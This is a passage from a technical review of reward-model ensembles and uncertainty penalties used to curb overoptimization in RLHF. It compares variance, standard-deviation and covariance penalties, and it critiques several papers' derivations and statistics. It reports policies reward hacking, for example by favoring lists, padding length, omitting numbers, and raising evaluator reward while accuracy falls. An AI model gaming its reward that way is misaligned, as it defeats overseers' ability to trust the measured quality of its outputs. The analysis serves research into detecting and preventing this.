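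The units of the KL coefficient β are the inverse of λ's. If every score doubles, β must double and λ must halve to leave the policy unchanged. Their product λβ has no units, so it can be compared across experiments. The rule that Hahami and colleagues derived, λ = 1/(2β), is consistent with this because it fixes the product at 0.5. With β at 0.01, the rule requires λ = 50. The penalty that worked for Coste and colleagues in 2023 used λ = 0.1 and 0.5, which are 500 and 100 times smaller, so the derivation does not support it. Either the variance across their five models greatly overstated the uncertainty that mattered, or the adversary in the derivation is far more powerful than the errors of a real reward model.

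A penalty on the standard deviation avoids the difficulty:

mean − κ × standard deviation.

Both terms are in points, so κ has no units and rescaling the scores never changes the choice. In the example, A beats B whenever κ is above about 0.24. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, penalizing each response for the amount by which its standard deviation exceeds the average seen so far in training. Subtracting the average keeps the rewards at a steady level but does not affect which of two responses scores higher.

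Zhai and colleagues also trained the members of the ensemble to differ from one another, because disagreement among members that differed only in their random starting values poorly signaled overoptimization. It rose sharply early in training and then barely distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones. With the more varied ensemble and the penalty, overoptimization disappeared in their summarization task over four runs. They concede that the penalty may also discourage good responses that are only slightly unfamiliar.

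The variance and standard-deviation penalties differ by more than their units. Suppose their coefficients are λ = 0.1 and κ = 0.4 respectively, so that both subtract 1.6 points for a standard deviation of 4. For a standard deviation of 1, the variance penalty subtracts 0.1 points and the standard-deviation penalty subtracts 0.4. For a standard deviation of 10, they subtract 10 and 4. The variance penalty barely penalizes small disagreements but heavily penalizes large ones, and it can even lead to rejecting a response that every reward model prefers. Sun and colleagues compared a standard-deviation penalty with their own measure, based on how far the score distributions of different responses overlap, and their measure did better. Their comparison doesn't show which of the two older penalties is better for an ensemble.

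Five models are very few for estimating a spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five normally distributed scores has a typical error of about 71% of the true variance. The same formula gives 100% for three scores. The relative error of the standard deviation is roughly half as large. Training makes these errors worse than ordinary noise because it favours responses whose variance happens to be underestimated.

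Choosing the standard deviation doesn't help if the members of an ensemble use different scales. A model whose scores are spread twice as widely as the rest has too much influence on both the mean and the disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) first puts every model on a common scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by a scale factor, both estimated from data kept apart from training and evaluation. Because each model gets a single correction, this doesn't remove differences in a model's zero point that may exist between prompts.

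### Charging each response or the whole policy

Uncertainty-weighted optimization penalizes each response for its own variance, without accounting for the policy as a whole. A portfolio manager who set a risk charge for each share separately and then added up the charges would similarly miss the main reason for holding a portfolio, which is that independent risks partly cancel.

An example with two prompts and two reward models is enough to show the difference. Suppose the policy gives one response to each prompt, and the models score the responses in one of two ways.

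| | Model 1's scores | Model 2's scores | Variance of each response's score | Policy's average under each model | Variance of that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered disagreement | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| Systematic disagreement | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 |

Penalizing each response separately gives a penalty of λ per response in both rows. But when the disagreement is scattered, the two models agree completely about the policy's average quality, and when it is systematic, they disagree about that average as much as about any single response.

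Penalizing each prompt separately can lead to a worse choice. Let λ be 1, and suppose that each prompt also has a safe response that both models score at 1.5. Each risky response has a mean score of 2 and a penalized score of 1, so the policy learns to give the safe response to both prompts. In the scattered case, this lowers the average score from 2 to 1.5 under both models. A penalty on the variance of the average would have kept the risky pair, with a penalized score of 2. In the systematic case, the risky pair scores only 1 under that penalty, so the safe pair is better.

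With more prompts the gap widens. If the policy answers N prompts, each response's score has variance s² across the models, and the models' deviations on any two prompts have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = s² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ].

Afrin and Shihab use the same formula for averaging over judges, with the number of judges in place of the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts and no correlation, the variance of the average is a thousandth of s². With a correlation of 0.1, it is about a tenth of s², a hundred times as large. Almost all the risk to the policy's average quality therefore comes from the systematic part of the disagreement, such as one model scoring long answers higher on every prompt when the others do not. The usual penalty gives this part the same weight as disagreement that would average out across prompts.

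Penalizing the variance on each prompt separately is correct for the total score over all the prompts when disagreement is scattered, because variances of independent risks add up. When disagreement is systematic, the same penalty is N times too small. For the average score, the penalty is right for systematic disagreement and N times too large for scattered disagreement. No choice of λ is right for both kinds of disagreement, because the penalty is the same for both while their risks differ by a factor of N.

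A penalty on the policy's average would work through covariance. Making a response slightly more likely changes the variance of the average in proportion to how the response's score moves with that average across the reward models, so each response would in effect earn

mean − 2λ × Cov(response's score, policy's average score).

In the capital asset pricing model, likewise, an asset's risk premium depends on its covariance with the market, not on its own variance. In the scattered example, the policy's average is 2 under both models, so the covariance is zero and neither response is penalized. In the systematic example, the covariance is 1 and each response is penalized by 2λ. A response can receive a bonus if it scores well under the models that give the rest of the policy low scores.

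Anyone who tried this would first have to remove the models' arbitrary zero points, because a difference in zero points looks exactly like systematic disagreement. In the second row of the table, for example, adding 2 to all of Model 2's scores makes the models agree perfectly. Measuring each model's average relative to the average it gives the reference policy solves this. If both models give the reference policy an average of 1, then Model 1's scores show an improvement of 2 points and Model 2's show none, so the disagreement is real.

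There is, however, a good reason to penalize each response separately. A portfolio's gains and losses go to the same owner, so a gain on one share makes up for a loss on another, but a language model's answers go to different people. In the scattered example, whichever reward model is right, one of the two users receives a response worth 1, and the other user's response worth 3 does not make up for it. If the bad answer is dangerous medical advice, the policy's average quality is the wrong thing to protect. A separate penalty on each response protects each user but lowers average quality somewhat.

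Ono and colleagues give a second argument, about what the policy learns. They compare a single worst case, chosen to lower the policy's average score as much as possible, with a separate worst case for each response. They say the single worst case penalizes a response whose ranking is certain just as much as one whose ranking a small change to the reward model would reverse. This is slightly overstated, because in their own formula the correction for a response depends on how closely its features (the numbers from which the reward model computes its score) line up with the average features of the policy's responses. This alignment is the counterpart of the covariance above. But the correction does not depend on how uncertain the response's own ranking is.

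Their own method implements the separate version without an ensemble. For each response, they calculate how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to move for the response's score to cross the average of its group, the set of responses sampled for the same prompt. Training then downweights responses that would cross easily and reverses the update for those that would cross most easily. Because they compare responses within a group and set the threshold as a percentile, neither the zero point nor the scale of the scores matters. This method beat an earlier one based on a single shared worst case in all six of their comparisons, by 1.2 to 13 points. But the earlier method beat the variance penalty in four of the six, so applying a penalty response by response is not enough to make it work well.

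## When every reward model makes the same mistake

A penalty on disagreement can lower the score of an overrated response only if the reward models disagree about it. Two months after Coste and colleagues published their results, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, described several kinds of response that whole ensembles overrated. A reward model starts as a language model trained on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and fine-tuning on comparisons then turns it into a scorer. The models in the earlier study's ensembles differed only in fine-tuning, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues also varied the pretraining.

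### Changing the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models at each size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarizing news without contradicting the article. People, not a gold model, made the comparisons used for the first two tasks.

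The 25 reward models were nearly equal in accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed more when used to choose among new responses. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick an average of 2.21 points higher than a single sampled summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored that pick 1.96 points higher, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 points higher. Reward models with the same pretraining therefore tended to overrate the same summaries.

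The models were then combined into ensembles of five. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all five came from one pretraining run, while in a pretraining ensemble each came from a different run. The fitting procedure pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero, to keep the models' zero points close together. Each ensemble chose one response from 64 summaries or 32 replies, and the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred that response to one from the starting policy. The penalty here is one standard deviation.

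| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Fine-tuning ensemble, penalized | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
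| Replies, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Using reward models with different pretraining raised the win rate of their average by 1.1 to 3.6 points in every case. The variance penalty raised the win rate in only three of twelve comparisons, by at most one point, and lowered it in every comparison on replies.

Failures were larger in PPO training. With the smallest reward models, cutting the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries by 1.39 points when the policy trained on a single model. The drop was 0.92 points with the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 0.45 with the mean of a pretraining ensemble. The variance penalty reduced the fine-tuning ensemble's drop to 0.83 but increased the pretraining ensemble's to 0.63. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the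 same cut in the KL coefficient raised scores.

Even those gains may be overstated, because the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was evaluating. Evaluations by PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimization.

The trained policies developed five habits that ensembling did not prevent. About half of their replies were lists, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the post. News summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting an article.

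These ensembles used the plain mean, so the experiment did not directly test the penalty against the five habits. But policies trained on the individual members mostly drifted in the same direction, which suggests there was little disagreement to penalize. Lists are a partial exception, because their share rose to about half for only three of the five members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

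### What disagreement leaves out

Suppose each reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error. Across the responses that a policy might write to a prompt, each model's error averages zero and has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. A simple way to produce this pattern is

error of model j = c + uⱼ,

where c is an error that all the models share and uⱼ is the model's own. Both vary from response to response. The shared part has variance ρs², and the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)s².

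Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels both the true quality and c, so disagreement depends only on the individual errors. Its expected size is

E[sample variance across models] = (1 − ρ)s²,

as Afrin and Shihab derive. This uses the usual sample variance, which divides by the number of models minus one. The variance of the error in the ensemble's mean follows the earlier formula for a policy's average score, with k models in place of N prompts, and equals ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/k. The table compares the two for five models with s² = 1.

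| Correlation between errors | Expected variance across models | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the reward models' errors become more correlated, the penalty shrinks while the risk grows. At a correlation of 0.9, disagreement reflects only a tenth of each model's error variance. Adding models reduces the individual part of the mean's error but leaves the shared part unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves the corresponding result for policies. As n grows, the true quality achieved by training on the mean of n independently drawn reward models approaches that achieved by training on the average model, including its bias, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

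A developer who knows the correlation is 0.9 could correct for it by multiplying λ by ten if the shared error on each response were always proportional to the disagreement about it, but nothing guarantees this. Suppose a correct but cautious answer deserves a 5 and receives scores of 4, 5 and 6, while a confident wrong answer deserves a 3 and receives a 6 from all three models. If we divide by three, as in the earlier examples, the variance is 0.67 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

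| λ | Cautious correct answer | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.93 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.33 | 6 |
| 10 | −1.67 | 6 |

The wrong answer scores highest at every λ, and its lead grows as λ rises. A larger λ magnifies differences in how much the models disagree about each response, including the noise from estimating a variance with only a few models. It adds no information about which responses have a large error that the models share.

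### How similar the errors are in newer models

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the choice of base model still matters for reward models built on newer models than T5. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, favored versions of "Freedom".

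The researchers also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The difference between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during training and largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons, but models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Five reward models built on Llama would probably share its preferences and show little disagreement about them. Mixing base models would reveal the difference, though a preference for freedom over love is not obviously an error.

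Some errors appear across families of reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on questions with known answers. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they began with an expression of doubt. Adding such an expression to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. An ensemble of these models would probably disagree little about a wrong answer that was stated confidently.

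The five models had different length biases. The oldest favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized length so heavily that they could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An ensemble containing both kinds would give these answers conflicting scores, so a variance penalty might help.

The clearest estimates of how strongly errors correlate come from language models acting as judges, not from trained reward models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such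 case. When all nine agreed, they were correct only 90.9% of the time.

Many of the questions were chosen because they divide people, but this explained at most 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, on a task of choosing the better of two responses. Newer models have overtaken several of the judges, including GPT-4o.

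A correlation of 0.39 leaves 61% of the error variance visible as disagreement, much more than the 10% in the earlier example. Errors in trained reward models may be more correlated. Afrin and Shihab report that four such models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. However, they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes would inflate the correlation.

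A separate test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. The variance-penalized choice was correct on 10.8% of problems and the plain mean's choice on 10.0%, a difference well within the noise. The model writing the answers was weak, and only 41% of problems had a correct answer among the 32, so this is a poor test of how a penalty would perform with a stronger model.

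Reward hacking can also occur with a group of evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several models to evaluate a policy's solutions to math problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. Accuracy had also collapsed late in training with a single evaluator.

### A residual the trader can measure

An airline that hedges jet fuel with crude eventually receives the fuel bill and can subtract the hedge's gains to measure the hedging error. Over many bills, the average squared error estimates the unhedgeable risk, as long as the market has not changed. If the errors still move with crude, the airline knows that its hedge ratio was wrong.

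A reward model ensemble can't be checked this way, because training provides scores but not the true quality they estimate. The airline would be in the same position if it never saw its bill and had only forecasts from five analysts using the same formula. Close agreement among the forecasts would not show how far the hedge had missed.

The two problems also differ in where the remaining error lies. In hedging, the risk that remains is the unhedgeable part, which is perpendicular to everything that trading can produce. In an ensemble, disagreement is perpendicular to the direction in which all the scores move together, and averaging cancels much of it. Error along that common direction remains in full. A variance penalty therefore responds to the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

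Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to determine the error that reward models share from their scores alone. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. If three models each give a response a 6, its true quality could be 6 with no error, or 3 with a shared error of 3.

Detecting a mistake that all the reward models share requires an outside measurement, such as a human judgment or an automatic check of a math answer. A single noisy measurement is not enough, because its own mistakes enter every comparison and look like a shared error. Two measurements with independent mistakes solve this, because the covariance between the reward models' errors measured against the first and their errors measured against the second equals the true covariance of those errors.

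Independent measurements are hard to find where reward models are most needed. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models kept out of the ensembles. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even on math, where an exact check was available, the researchers estimated that a useful bound on the error would need about 100,000 pairs of responses, and they had only 80.

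Testing for an error that somebody already suspects takes much less data. Fein and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that were identical except for an expression of doubt, and found the average difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two versions. Removing that component from the representations reduced the bias against doubt without significantly lowering general accuracy. The same approach worked for length. It did not work for flattery, which did not correspond to any single component, and it cannot be used on errors that nobody has thought of.

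### Other estimates of uncertainty

One possible remedy is to train the members of an ensemble to differ. Zhai and colleagues do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the base model fixed and trains small additional matrices for each reward model. Their training objective favors matrices that point in different directions. It measures this with the nuclear norm, a convenient substitute for counting independent directions.

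The ensemble members still share the same base model, so they can inherit its biases. Members with different weights can also make the same errors. Training fits only their average score to the human comparisons, so their individual scores may differ in ways that cancel in the average and have little to do with real doubt about a response.

Zhai and colleagues check the result with expected calibration error, which groups comparisons by the reward model's predicted probability and measures how far each group's prediction is from its actual accuracy. Predictions made with 70% confidence, for example, should be right about 70% of the time. This test is useful on ordinary comparisons, but it can miss an error that rarely matters there, and that error can still dominate once a policy produces many responses that trigger it.

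Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Its last layer turns a list of numbers representing the response, called an embedding, into a score. If e is the embedding, the uncertainty is

b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M summarizes the embeddings in the training data and b sets the overall scale. The formula closely resembles the standard error of a prediction in linear regression. Suppose the training data contains 100 responses with embedding (1, 0) and one with embedding (0, 1), and the method adds 1 to each diagonal entry of M for stability. A new response of the common type has an uncertainty of 0.10b, while one of the rare type has an uncertainty of 0.71b.

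This estimate can flag an unfamiliar response even when every member of an ensemble would give it the same score, which addresses the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified. In a synthetic test with a known true reward, Zhang and colleagues found that the estimate tracked the reward model's error well. But the theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network and attributes the uncertainty to the last layer's weights. If the embedding fails to separate good answers from confident ones, or if the human labels favor longer answers, more data of the same kind will reduce the estimated uncertainty without removing the error. The human data that Eisenstein and colleagues used contained some lists, though they were uncommon, so the estimate might not flag a reply in list form as unfamiliar.

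Zhang and colleagues also apply the estimate to the policy as a whole. They find the plausible last-layer weights that minimize the policy's average lead over a set of reference responses. Each response then receives a penalty proportional to the covariance between its score and that average lead. This is close to the covariance penalty described for ensembles, but with uncertain weights instead of different reward models.

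A third approach trains one reward model to predict both a mean and a standard deviation for each response. If the means are r₁ and r₂ and the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the chance that people prefer the first response is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

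As with ensemble scores, this change of scale can reverse which response scores higher under a variance penalty. Suppose response A has a mean and standard deviation of 1, response B has a mean and standard deviation of 2, and λ is 0.3. B then scores 0.8 and A scores 0.7. Doubling the means and standard deviations changes B's score to −0.8 and A's to 0.8, although people prefer B 67% of the time in both cases.

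Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchor labels, which record whether a response exceeds a lower and an upper quality mark. If the marks are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. On four datasets where people often disagreed, the method improved both the reward models and the policies trained with them.

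The standard deviation in this model, however, represents variation in what people prefer, not the reward model's uncertainty about those preferences. It can be large when people disagree about a response, even if the model has estimated their preferences perfectly, and more data will not make it disappear. The anchors are also a weak point because Fang and colleagues obtained them from other reward models or language-model judges. If those models overrate confident wrong answers too, the anchors will place such answers above both marks, and the new reward model will learn to give them a high mean.

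## A policy update weighted by reward variance

The penalties examined so far lower the score of an uncertain response. A developer can instead leave the score unchanged and limit how far the policy acts on it. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) do this by penalizing changes to a response's probability more heavily when its score is uncertain. Their method is closer to portfolio theory than other work on training, and they compare their solution with the Sharpe ratio. But their formula omits the riskless rate, so uncertainty can count in a response's favor.

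### A charge that depends on the variance

The method assumes that a response's score R is its true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. It also assumes that each response has its own error variance σ² and that errors on different responses are independent. The zero mean rules out an error that all the reward models share, and independence rules out a reward model that scores every response too high.

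Suppose the policy changes the probability of each response to a prompt by d. The estimated improvement over the reference policy is the sum of d × R over all responses, and the variance of that estimate is the sum of d² × σ². The theoretical version of the method maximizes the average score while keeping this variance below a limit. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one response to another adds 0.02 to the variance if both responses have a reward variance of 1, and 0.10 if one has a variance of 9 instead. Fund managers face a similar rule when clients limit how far a fund's returns may deviate from an index.

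For language models, Banerjee and colleagues replace the squared changes with a weighted form of the usual KL penalty, which fits existing PPO software. The policy maximizes the average, over its own responses, of

R − β × σ² × log(new probability / reference probability).

They give the solution as

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(R / (βσ²)),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. The standard formula has exp(score/β), so σ² is the only addition. With β at 1, a score of 2 multiplies a response's weight by 7.4 if σ² is 1, but only by 1.6 if σ² is 4. If every response has the same variance, the method is an ordinary KL penalty with a different coefficient.

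Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice among three responses whose true rewards average 1.48. The first has the lowest true reward and the noisiest score, and the reference policy chooses each response a third of the time. They simulated 1,000 sets of scores. A policy that ignored the variances did worse than the reference policy 39% of the time, while one that used them did worse 0.15% of the time. (A count out of 1,000 can't equal 0.15%, so the second figure presumably comes from a fitted curve.)

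In this example the noisiest response is also the worst. Suppose instead that the true rewards are 2, 1.2 and 1.25, which have the same average, and that the variances are 1, 0.01 and 0.01. Even if every score equals the true reward, the exponents with β = 1 are 2, 120 and 125. The policy then almost always gives the third response, so its average reward is about 1.25, less than the reference policy's.

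### How the guarantee depends on the number of responses

Two theorems support the method. The first concerns a cautious estimate of the improvement: the estimated improvement minus c standard deviations. Banerjee and colleagues state that the highest value this estimate can reach is no greater than the best true improvement, with probability at least

1 − exp(−n/c²),

where n is the number of possible prompt-response pairs. This cannot be right. A larger c lowers the estimate, which can only make the statement more likely to hold. Yet for n = 100 the stated probability falls from 63% when c is 10 to 1% when c is 100.

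The paper's proof leads to 1 − exp(−c²/n), with the fraction in the exponent inverted, and this rises with c as it should. This expression is still only approximate, because the proof requires c² to exceed the sum of the squares of n standard normal errors, which averages n. For 95% confidence, c must be about 11 when n is 100, and about 101 when n is 10,000.

A value of c = 1.645 would be enough for a policy change fixed before seeing the scores, regardless of the number of responses. A larger c is needed because the change is chosen after seeing them. In the simplest form of overoptimization, a policy that can move in n independent directions can move in one where the scores overstate the improvement by about √n standard deviations.

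Language models have too many possible responses for this guarantee to be useful. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word fragments, and responses in these experiments could be 32 fragments long, so there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible responses and c would have to be about 10⁷⁵. A useful guarantee would have to use the fact that a reward model makes similar errors on similar responses, which the independence assumption rules out. Zhang and colleagues use this fact by placing the uncertainty in the weights of the reward model's last layer, so the number of directions depends on the size of the embedding, not the number of responses.

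The second theorem compares the chance of doing worse than the reference policy with and without the variance weights. The ordinary policy must keep the sum of its squared changes below ε, while the cautious policy must keep its weighted sum below ε times the smallest variance, a limit that is never looser and usually tighter. If the variances are 1 and 100, for example, the cautious policy can change the more uncertain response's probability by at most a tenth as much as the ordinary policy can.

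This restriction on step size does not create an unfair advantage, because the theorem concerns only whether a policy improves on the reference policy. A shorter step makes a gain or loss smaller but does not turn a loss into a gain, so the lower risk comes from moving in a better direction. The restriction does reduce the size of the gains, which the theorem does not measure.

The proof also doesn't enforce the requirement that probabilities sum to one. It adds a multiple of each score to the corresponding probability, so if every score is positive, every probability rises. Subtracting an average of the scores first fixes this. For the cautious policy, that average weights each score by 1/σ². The same argument then works for differences between scores, provided the steps are small enough that no probability becomes negative. With this correction, the theorem holds under its assumptions.

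### Eighty policies for each method

The main experiments covered seven combinations of language model and reward source. For each, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty. GPT-2 trained on the average score of ten reward models, and a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, another language model rated each text's aesthetic value as a range between 1 and 100, and training used a random score from that range. The range was supposed to be wider where people would disagree.

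Risk in the table is the share of policies with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

| Policy and reward source | Mean reward, ordinary / weighted | Variance, ordinary / weighted | Risk, ordinary / weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.076 / 0.012 | 0.29 / 0.05 |
| Mistral, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 / 29.25 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.41 |
| Mistral, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 / 33.06 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.36 / 0.07 |
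| Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 / 45.98 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.18 / 0.06 |
| Qwen, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 / 28.36 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.29 / 0.24 |
| Qwen, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 / 32.13 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.39 / 0.16 |
| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 / 46.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.29 / 0.24 |

The weighted penalty reduced the variance across policies by a factor of 2.5 to 9, with no statistically significant differences in mean reward. Banerjee and colleagues also report a significant fall in risk in every row. They give p-values between 0.028 and 0.042 for the three smallest reductions, but the test they name, applied to 80 policies in each group, gives about 0.2 for all three. The other four reductions remain significant.

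The benefit also depended on how much the variances differed, as the theory predicts. When Gemini 2.0 Flash rated Qwen on a scale from 1 to 100, the weighted penalty reduced the variance across policies by a factor of 4.5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where uncertainty was more uniform, the reduction was only a factor of 1.8.

The equal means in the six rows for Mistral and Qwen are little evidence of how much caution reduces the reward, because training hardly raised it. If the results are roughly normal, the figures imply a gain in true reward of at most about a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale. Qwen's learning rate was about 4,500 times smaller than GPT-2's.

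In those six rows, the "true" reward is also the midpoint of the range from which training drew its scores, so the noise averages zero. If the rating model overrates flowery prose, the midpoint is too high as well, so the experiment cannot detect a bias that the training scores and the "true" reward share. Training also draws new noise each time it scores a text, whereas a reward model's errors recur, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

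The GPT-2 result is more informative because a different model supplied the true reward. But all the GPT-2 policies were trained on the same average of ten reward models, so the variation among them comes from randomness in training and sampling, while the theory is about errors in the reward model.

In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) tested the theory more directly. They used GPT-2 to continue film reviews and, with each method, trained four policies on each of ten reward models. The reference policy's reward averaged 0.19. Ordinary training raised it to 0.34, while the weighted penalty raised it to 0.22, a gain one-fifth as large.

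The variance fell from 0.06 to 0.012, but this did not make up for the smaller gain. If the results were roughly normal, about 39% of the weighted policies did worse than the reference average, compared with about 27% of the ordinary ones. In both GPT-2 experiments, the researchers chose β to give the two groups a similar KL divergence from the reference policy, so overall distance from that policy probably doesn't explain these results. The two experiments used different prompts and response lengths, and it is unclear which of these differences, if either, explains why weighting reduced the gain more in one experiment than in the other.

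### A Sharpe ratio without a riskless rate

Banerjee and Gopalan call R/σ² the Sharpe ratio, while the 2025 paper describes it as analogous to the Sharpe ratio. CFA Institute's *Sharpe ratio and the information ratio* defines the Sharpe ratio as the expected return minus the riskless rate, divided by the standard deviation. R/σ² divides by the variance instead and does not subtract a riskless rate.

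Dividing by the variance makes R/σ² more like the amount that a mean-variance investor puts into a single risky asset:

(expected return − riskless rate) / (2λ × variance).

This is arguably a better analogy, since the policy sets how much probability each response gets. But unlike a Sharpe ratio, the exponent changes with the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles R and quadruples σ², so the exponent halves and the policy moves less.

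The lack of a riskless rate is a bigger problem. If a savings account pays 5%, a risky asset with an expected return of 3% has an excess return of −2%, and a cautious investor would not buy it. An excess return of zero matches what the investor could earn without risk, but a reward score of zero has no comparable meaning because human comparisons don't determine the zero point.

If a response has a score of −2 and β is 1, its exponent is −2 when the variance is 1 and −0.5 when the variance is 4. The extra uncertainty therefore makes the response about 4.5 times as likely relative to the other responses. Under the penalty that Hahami and colleagues derived, the same increase in variance lowers the score from −2.5 to −4. Singha's rule, which divides a reward by one plus a multiple of its uncertainty, also favors uncertain responses when the reward is negative.

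A policy can reasonably move less when a score is uncertain. An investor who has shorted an asset with a negative excess return will reduce the short position if the variance rises, and a policy that is cutting the probability of a bad response should likewise cut it less if the score may be wrong. But the formula can also make the policy favor that response over one that is both better and more certain, which it should not do. If one response scores −1 with a variance of 1 and another scores −2 with a variance of 4, their exponents are −1 and −0.5. Starting from equal probabilities, the worse and less certain response ends up with 62%.

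The mistake is in the derivation, where Banerjee and colleagues divide the objective by σ² inside the average, as if it were the same for every response. This changes the problem they are solving. Solving the original problem, with probabilities that sum to one for each prompt, gives

new probability = reference probability × exp((R − μ)/(βσ²) − 1).

The number μ is set for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one, and it corresponds to the riskless rate. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt raises μ by 10 and leaves the policy unchanged. If all the variances are equal, μ cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so the standard formula does not need it.

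PPO software would usually converge to a slightly different policy, because it subtracts the penalty from each sampled response's reward and then treats the result as fixed, even though the penalty depends on the policy. This is harmless with an ordinary KL penalty, since the term it omits averages to zero. That term does not average to zero when the penalty is weighted by variance, so training would converge to a policy with the exponent (R − μ)/(βσ²), without the −1.

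The table compares the three exponents for two responses that each start at 50%. One has a variance of 1 and the other 4, and β is 1. The entries give the final probability of the lower-variance response.

| Exponent | Both score 2 | Both score −2 | More certain scores −1, less certain scores −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula: R/(βσ²) | 82% | 18% | 38% |
| Exact solution: (R − μ)/(βσ²) − 1 | 74% | 74% | 79% |
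| PPO shortcut: (R − μ)/(βσ²) | 50% | 50% | 59% |

Lowering both scores from 2 to −2 doesn't change which response people prefer, but it does change which one the published formula selects. The shift doesn't affect the two versions with a benchmark.

The exact solution favors the more certain response even when the scores are equal, because the weighted penalty, unlike an ordinary KL divergence, can be negative and so act as a bonus. For example, moving from 50–50 to 60–40 in favor of the more certain response gives a penalty of −0.25.

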